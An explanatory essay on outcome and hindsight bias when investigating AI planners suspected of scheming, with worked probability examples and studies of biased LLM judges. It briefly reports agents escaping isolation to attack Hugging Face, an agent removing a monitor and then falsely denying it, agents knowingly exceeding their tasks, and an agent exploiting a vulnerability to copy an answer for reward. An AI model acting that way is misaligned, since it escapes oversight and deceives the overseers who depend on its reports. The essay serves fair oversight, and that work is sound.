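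The students gave an average rating of 0.85 if the patient survived and −0.05 if he died. Only 20 students took part, but the pattern held across similar cases. When the experimenters asked eight of them whether outcomes should count, seven said no, yet those seven also gave higher ratings when the outcome was good.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision scored 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure, so the average participant thought it was right even after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants said that outcomes should count. But the 44 who said outcomes shouldn't count also gave higher ratings after a success. Nobody rated the decision without knowing the ending, so the experiment doesn't show whether success raised the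 ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

People also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man took a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A reviewer who refuses a plan may similarly look wise or timid depending on what happens at a competitor that approved one like it.

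Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when an evaluator can't see what the decision-maker knew. They consider it especially useful when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive the evaluator. This reasoning applies much better to a planner that may be hiding its purpose than to a reviewer whose information is all on file. After a bad outcome, the company therefore has to ask separately whether the early step was a set-up and whether approving it was a mistake. The outcome is evidence only for the first question.

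### Was the step a set-up?

Suppose 1,000 sequences of plans begin with the same step, such as opening an outside account. Ten of them are staged, and all ten end badly. Of the 990 honest ones, 40 also end badly.

| | Ended badly | Ended well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Honest | 40 | 950 | 990 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Before the outcome is known, the chance that a given sequence is staged is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Among sequences that ended badly, it is 10 in 50, or 20%. A bad outcome is therefore evidence of staging, because it makes staging 20 times as likely. But an investigator who treats every bad outcome as the result of a plot will be wrong four times out of five. In the US audit of cash seizures, a similar share of owners had money that showed no sign of any other offence.

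The kind of harm that occurred can be stronger evidence of a scheme than the fact that something went wrong. If the customer data ended up with a paying buyer in eight of the ten staged sequences and in two of the 40 honest ones, a sequence with that ending has an 80% chance of being staged. Investigators should therefore ask which endings a schemer would have wanted. An outage that helped nobody is weak evidence of a scheme, even if it did a lot of damage.

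Hindsight bias distorts judgment most in the next stage, when the investigator rereads the early steps. Suppose she finds five that are equally common in staged and honest sequences. They should leave her estimate of the probability of a plot at 20%. But if knowing the outcome makes each step seem twice as likely in a staged sequence as in an honest one, she in effect counts the outcome six times, once openly and once more for each step. This raises her odds of a plot from 1:4 to 8:1, or a probability of about 89%.

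The word "intentional" causes a further problem because people may apply it differently to harmful and helpful side effects. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about the chairman of a company. The chairman hears that a new programme will increase profits and harm the environment, replies that he doesn't care about the environment, and starts the programme. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said he did not help it intentionally. A second experiment, about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill, gave a similar result.

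The chairman knew about the side effect in both versions and had the same attitude to it. People apparently call a foreseen side effect intentional more readily when it is bad. Knobe suggests that this follows from how people assign blame, since participants blamed the harmful chairman a lot and gave the helpful one very little praise. His experiments don't show that people also see intent in harm that nobody foresaw.

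In the mail-order company's case, a planner could expose the database "intentionally" in the chairman's sense without having prepared a theft. An investigator would do better to avoid the word and ask whether the planner foresaw the exposure, and whether it chose the step because of the exposure or would have made the same request if the account could never send files. The second question separates a staged sequence from an ordinary plan with a side effect the planner ignored. A developer can sometimes test it by rerunning the planner with an account that cannot send files.

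### Was the approval a mistake?

American courts often describe negligence with a formula by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss it would cause. The jury has to use the probability as it looked beforehand, even though it is only hearing the case because the accident happened.

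Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how well people judge an earlier decision once they know its outcome. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 each winter to watch the bridge, or risk a flood that would do $1 million of damage. By Hand's formula, the operator was worth paying for if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

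One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, and only 24% wanted to hire the operator. The others heard the same witnesses at a trial after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 57% found that the city should have hired one. The judge had told them to use only the information available when the city decided. In half the trials, the judge also warned about hindsight and asked the jurors to imagine how events could have gone differently. With the warning, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% without it.

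The participants were students who decided alone, whereas a real jury would discuss the case. A trial also focuses more on blame than a planning hearing does, which could explain some of the difference. But every lawsuit has that focus, so this explanation wouldn't reassure a city official.

A flood is evidence about the yearly risk of flooding. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the yearly risk is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 25%. Her overall estimate is 9%, so the city shouldn't hire the operator. If there is a flood in the first winter, she should conclude that the higher figure is more likely than she had thought, and her estimate for the next winter rises to about 16%. The city should now hire an operator, but its decision not to hire one the year before was still correct, because it was based on the 9% estimate.

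Suppose 1,000 sequences of actions each include a request for an account. The reviewer can't tell the requests apart, and 5% of the sequences will end badly. If each account brings a benefit of 10 and each bad ending does a harm of 100, the expected harm per request is 0.05 × 100 = 5, which is less than the benefit. She was therefore right to approve every request, including the 50 that ended badly. If the benefit had been only 3, every approval would have been a mistake, even in the 950 cases where nothing went wrong.

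Knowing very little does not by itself excuse the approver. Suppose checking the inventory takes effort worth 1 unit and would have let her stop half of the bad sequences. On average, the check prevents 2.5 units of harm and loses 0.25 units of benefit, so she should have checked. She should also have checked the requests that ended well, so a company that blames her for not checking only after a theft is punishing her for bad luck as well as for her mistake.

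Reviewers who expect to be judged in hindsight will protect themselves. Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who fear hindsight in court to spend more on precautions than the risks justify. If each account brings a benefit of 10, a reviewer who refuses all 1,000 requests avoids a harm of 5,000 but gives up a benefit of 10,000.

### Looking back at the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI concluded only that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response to the July attack. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is a stronger claim, because an earlier response can still fail. For example, replacing the compromised store in July didn't stop agents from building a new message board.

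The signals also differ in how much their significance depends on later events. The stray file of 8 May meant almost nothing on its own. But the escape to the internet in late May, which an internal team noticed at the time, and the alert of 27 June both showed when they occurred that isolation had failed.

The decision on 27 June to let the test continue can therefore be criticised without reference to Hugging Face. If stopping the test for two days would have done 1 unit of harm and a serious break-out 1,000, then under Hand's formula stopping would be justified at any probability of a break-out above 0.1%. Those numbers are invented, and a fair judgement would need the real ones. It would also need the number of similar alerts that had led to nothing in the months before, since the on-call staff may have dealt with dozens.

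Historians have argued over the same problem in the case of Pearl Harbor. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote that a signal is always clear after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it. In *Hindsight bias*, he credits her book with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, for missing signals buried in noise.

The agents' intentions are even harder to judge fairly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI, meaning AI that covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to their animals too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. It urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. Its authors work at the UK AI Security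 Institute, a government body with no obvious interest in playing down the risk.

Hindsight makes the first two mistakes more tempting. People retell a transcript because it ended in something alarming, and readers then look for a motive that would explain the ending. For instance, the false denial by the Astra agent that had removed a monitor is well known because someone checked it. Measuring how often the same model wrongly denies harmless actions would be less exciting, but it would show whether the denial had anything to do with monitoring.

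The warning applies less well to the attack itself. METR counted the reasons of 100 agents instead of picking out the most striking one, and some agents wrote that they were exceeding their task as they did so. Those statements can't be a product of hindsight because they were written before the outcome. Hindsight could still have affected how they were interpreted, since METR's staff and the AI agents that helped them all read the transcripts knowing how the attack had ended.

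Developers can also make the opposite mistake and reward a bad step because it worked. The Next Web describes an agent in training that was supposed to recreate a program. It exploited a vulnerability to read the original, copied the answer and received a reward for completing the task. A human evaluator who looked only at the finished program would have made the same mistake. MONA avoids this by rating a step before anyone sees its result.

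### AI models as investigators

A company with thousands of old plans will probably ask a language model to review them, and such models have related weaknesses. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that could run its own checks on another agent's work. The agent had moved a database of 200 rows, and the judge confirmed that all of them had arrived and scored the work 0.99. A second judge confirmed this too, but it had received a false warning from a supposed expert, and it scored the work 0.70 and failed it. A note that a plan later led to a theft could have a similar effect, even if the model checks everything else correctly.

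*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI judges saw earlier scores that the experimenters had assigned at random. Seeing these scores compromised the independence of the judges' own. An investigator that sees the reviewer's risk estimate or a colleague's verdict before judging the approval is therefore not giving an independent second opinion.

Past verdicts also affect new approvals. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, had models decide borderline refund and insurance requests, with three similar past cases for guidance. On 65 requests under nine real companies' and agencies' policies, they changed only the past cases' recorded decisions, from denial to approval. This raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 percentage points. The effect on two other models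 was roughly 30 points in the tests run on them. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request, the effect on DeepSeek fell to 9 points.

Suppose that after a theft, the mail-order company marks the approval of the outside account as a mistake. An AI reviewer that retrieves this record may treat it as a policy and start refusing nearly identical requests, even though 95% of them would have ended well in the earlier example. The company should mark an old approval as wrong only if it was wrong given the information available at the time, and should record the later outcome separately.

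None of these experiments isolates outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) comes closer, because its tests of AI judges include "fallacy oversight", the tendency to overlook reasoning errors when the final answer is correct. But a correct answer is usually some evidence of correct reasoning, whereas a patient's survival is no evidence of whether a decision was good when everyone knows the risk was 8%.

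A simple, direct test would be to give a model the record of an approval with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, and ask whether the approval was a mistake. If the model's answer is yes for 40% of records without an ending and 50% of those with a bad one, about 390 records of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The version without an ending, which Aiyer and colleagues lacked, would show the direction of the bias.

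Language models have one advantage over people in judging earlier approvals. A person who has heard about a theft can't forget it, but the company can start a fresh copy of a model and not tell it about the theft. This works for a company's internal records, though it wouldn't for a famous incident that the model had read about in training.

### Fairer ways to look back

The simplest remedy is to record the reviewer's reasons and a forecast at the time of approval. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people had to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had, and for events they believed hadn't happened, lower ones. So after an incident, a reviewer's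 memory of what she thought when she gave approval is unreliable, even if she is honest.

This is better evidence that a record is needed than that a record makes judges fairer. Work by Sezer and colleagues, which Aiyer and colleagues cite, gives some support for the second claim. People showed less outcome bias when the experimenters drew attention to a decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement.

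Forecasts also let the company use outcomes to evaluate reviewers properly. It can learn very little about a reviewer from one theft after she forecast a 5% risk. But if she gives 200 plans a 5% risk, about ten should end badly. If 20 do, her forecasts were probably too low, because accurate forecasts would produce 20 or more bad outcomes only about 0.3% of the time. The company can use the same count to identify a reviewer who protects herself by writing 30% next to every plan.

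A second remedy is to hide the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether a defendant was negligent before they learn what happened. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but also very hard to do, since jurors can guess from the trial itself that a flood happened. The evidence is indirect. Their planning hearing was in effect a trial without an outcome, and 24% of participants in it wanted an operator, compared with 57% of those who knew the outcome.

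A company can hide outcomes from a review panel more easily than a court can hide them from a jury. It can give the panel the plan, the inventory and the reviewer's notes exactly as they were on the day of approval, and ask what the panel would have done. The company still needs to keep the panel from guessing the outcomes, because a panel that receives only cases that went wrong can infer how each one ended.

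The panel should review sequences of approved actions that ended well alongside those that ended badly, so it can check whether a apparent warning sign was more common before bad outcomes. Suppose it receives 50 sequences that ended badly and 150 that ended well, and sees a warning sign in 30 of the bad ones and 90 of the good ones. The sign appeared in 60% of each group, so it did not help predict which would end badly. An inquiry into the bad cases alone would have reported that reviewers missed warnings in 60% of them. The company should also tell the panel that only 5% of all such sequences end badly, or the panel may mistake the 25% in its sample for the real risk.

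Seeing both kinds of ending may also reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey's students rated the same decision twice, once with a success and once with a failure. They gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, often because they remembered their earlier answer. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one ending and found a much larger effect, though they warn against comparing the two designs directly.

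No known technique removes hindsight bias entirely. Merely telling investigators to beware of it is the weakest remedy, as the flood trial showed. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the more successful experiments made people write down reasons why things could have turned out differently. A rule could likewise require an investigator to write down two ordinary explanations for an outside account, and what she would expect to find in the records if each were true, before she calls the account preparation.

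When the company wants to know whether a planner was scheming, permanently hiding the outcome from the investigator would be a mistake, because the outcome raised the chance of scheming from 1% to 20%. She can rate the early steps and record her ratings before learning the outcome, so that she counts it only once. If she finds the steps twice as likely from a scheming planner as from an innocent one, the chance of scheming is about 2% before she learns of a bad outcome and 33% afterwards.
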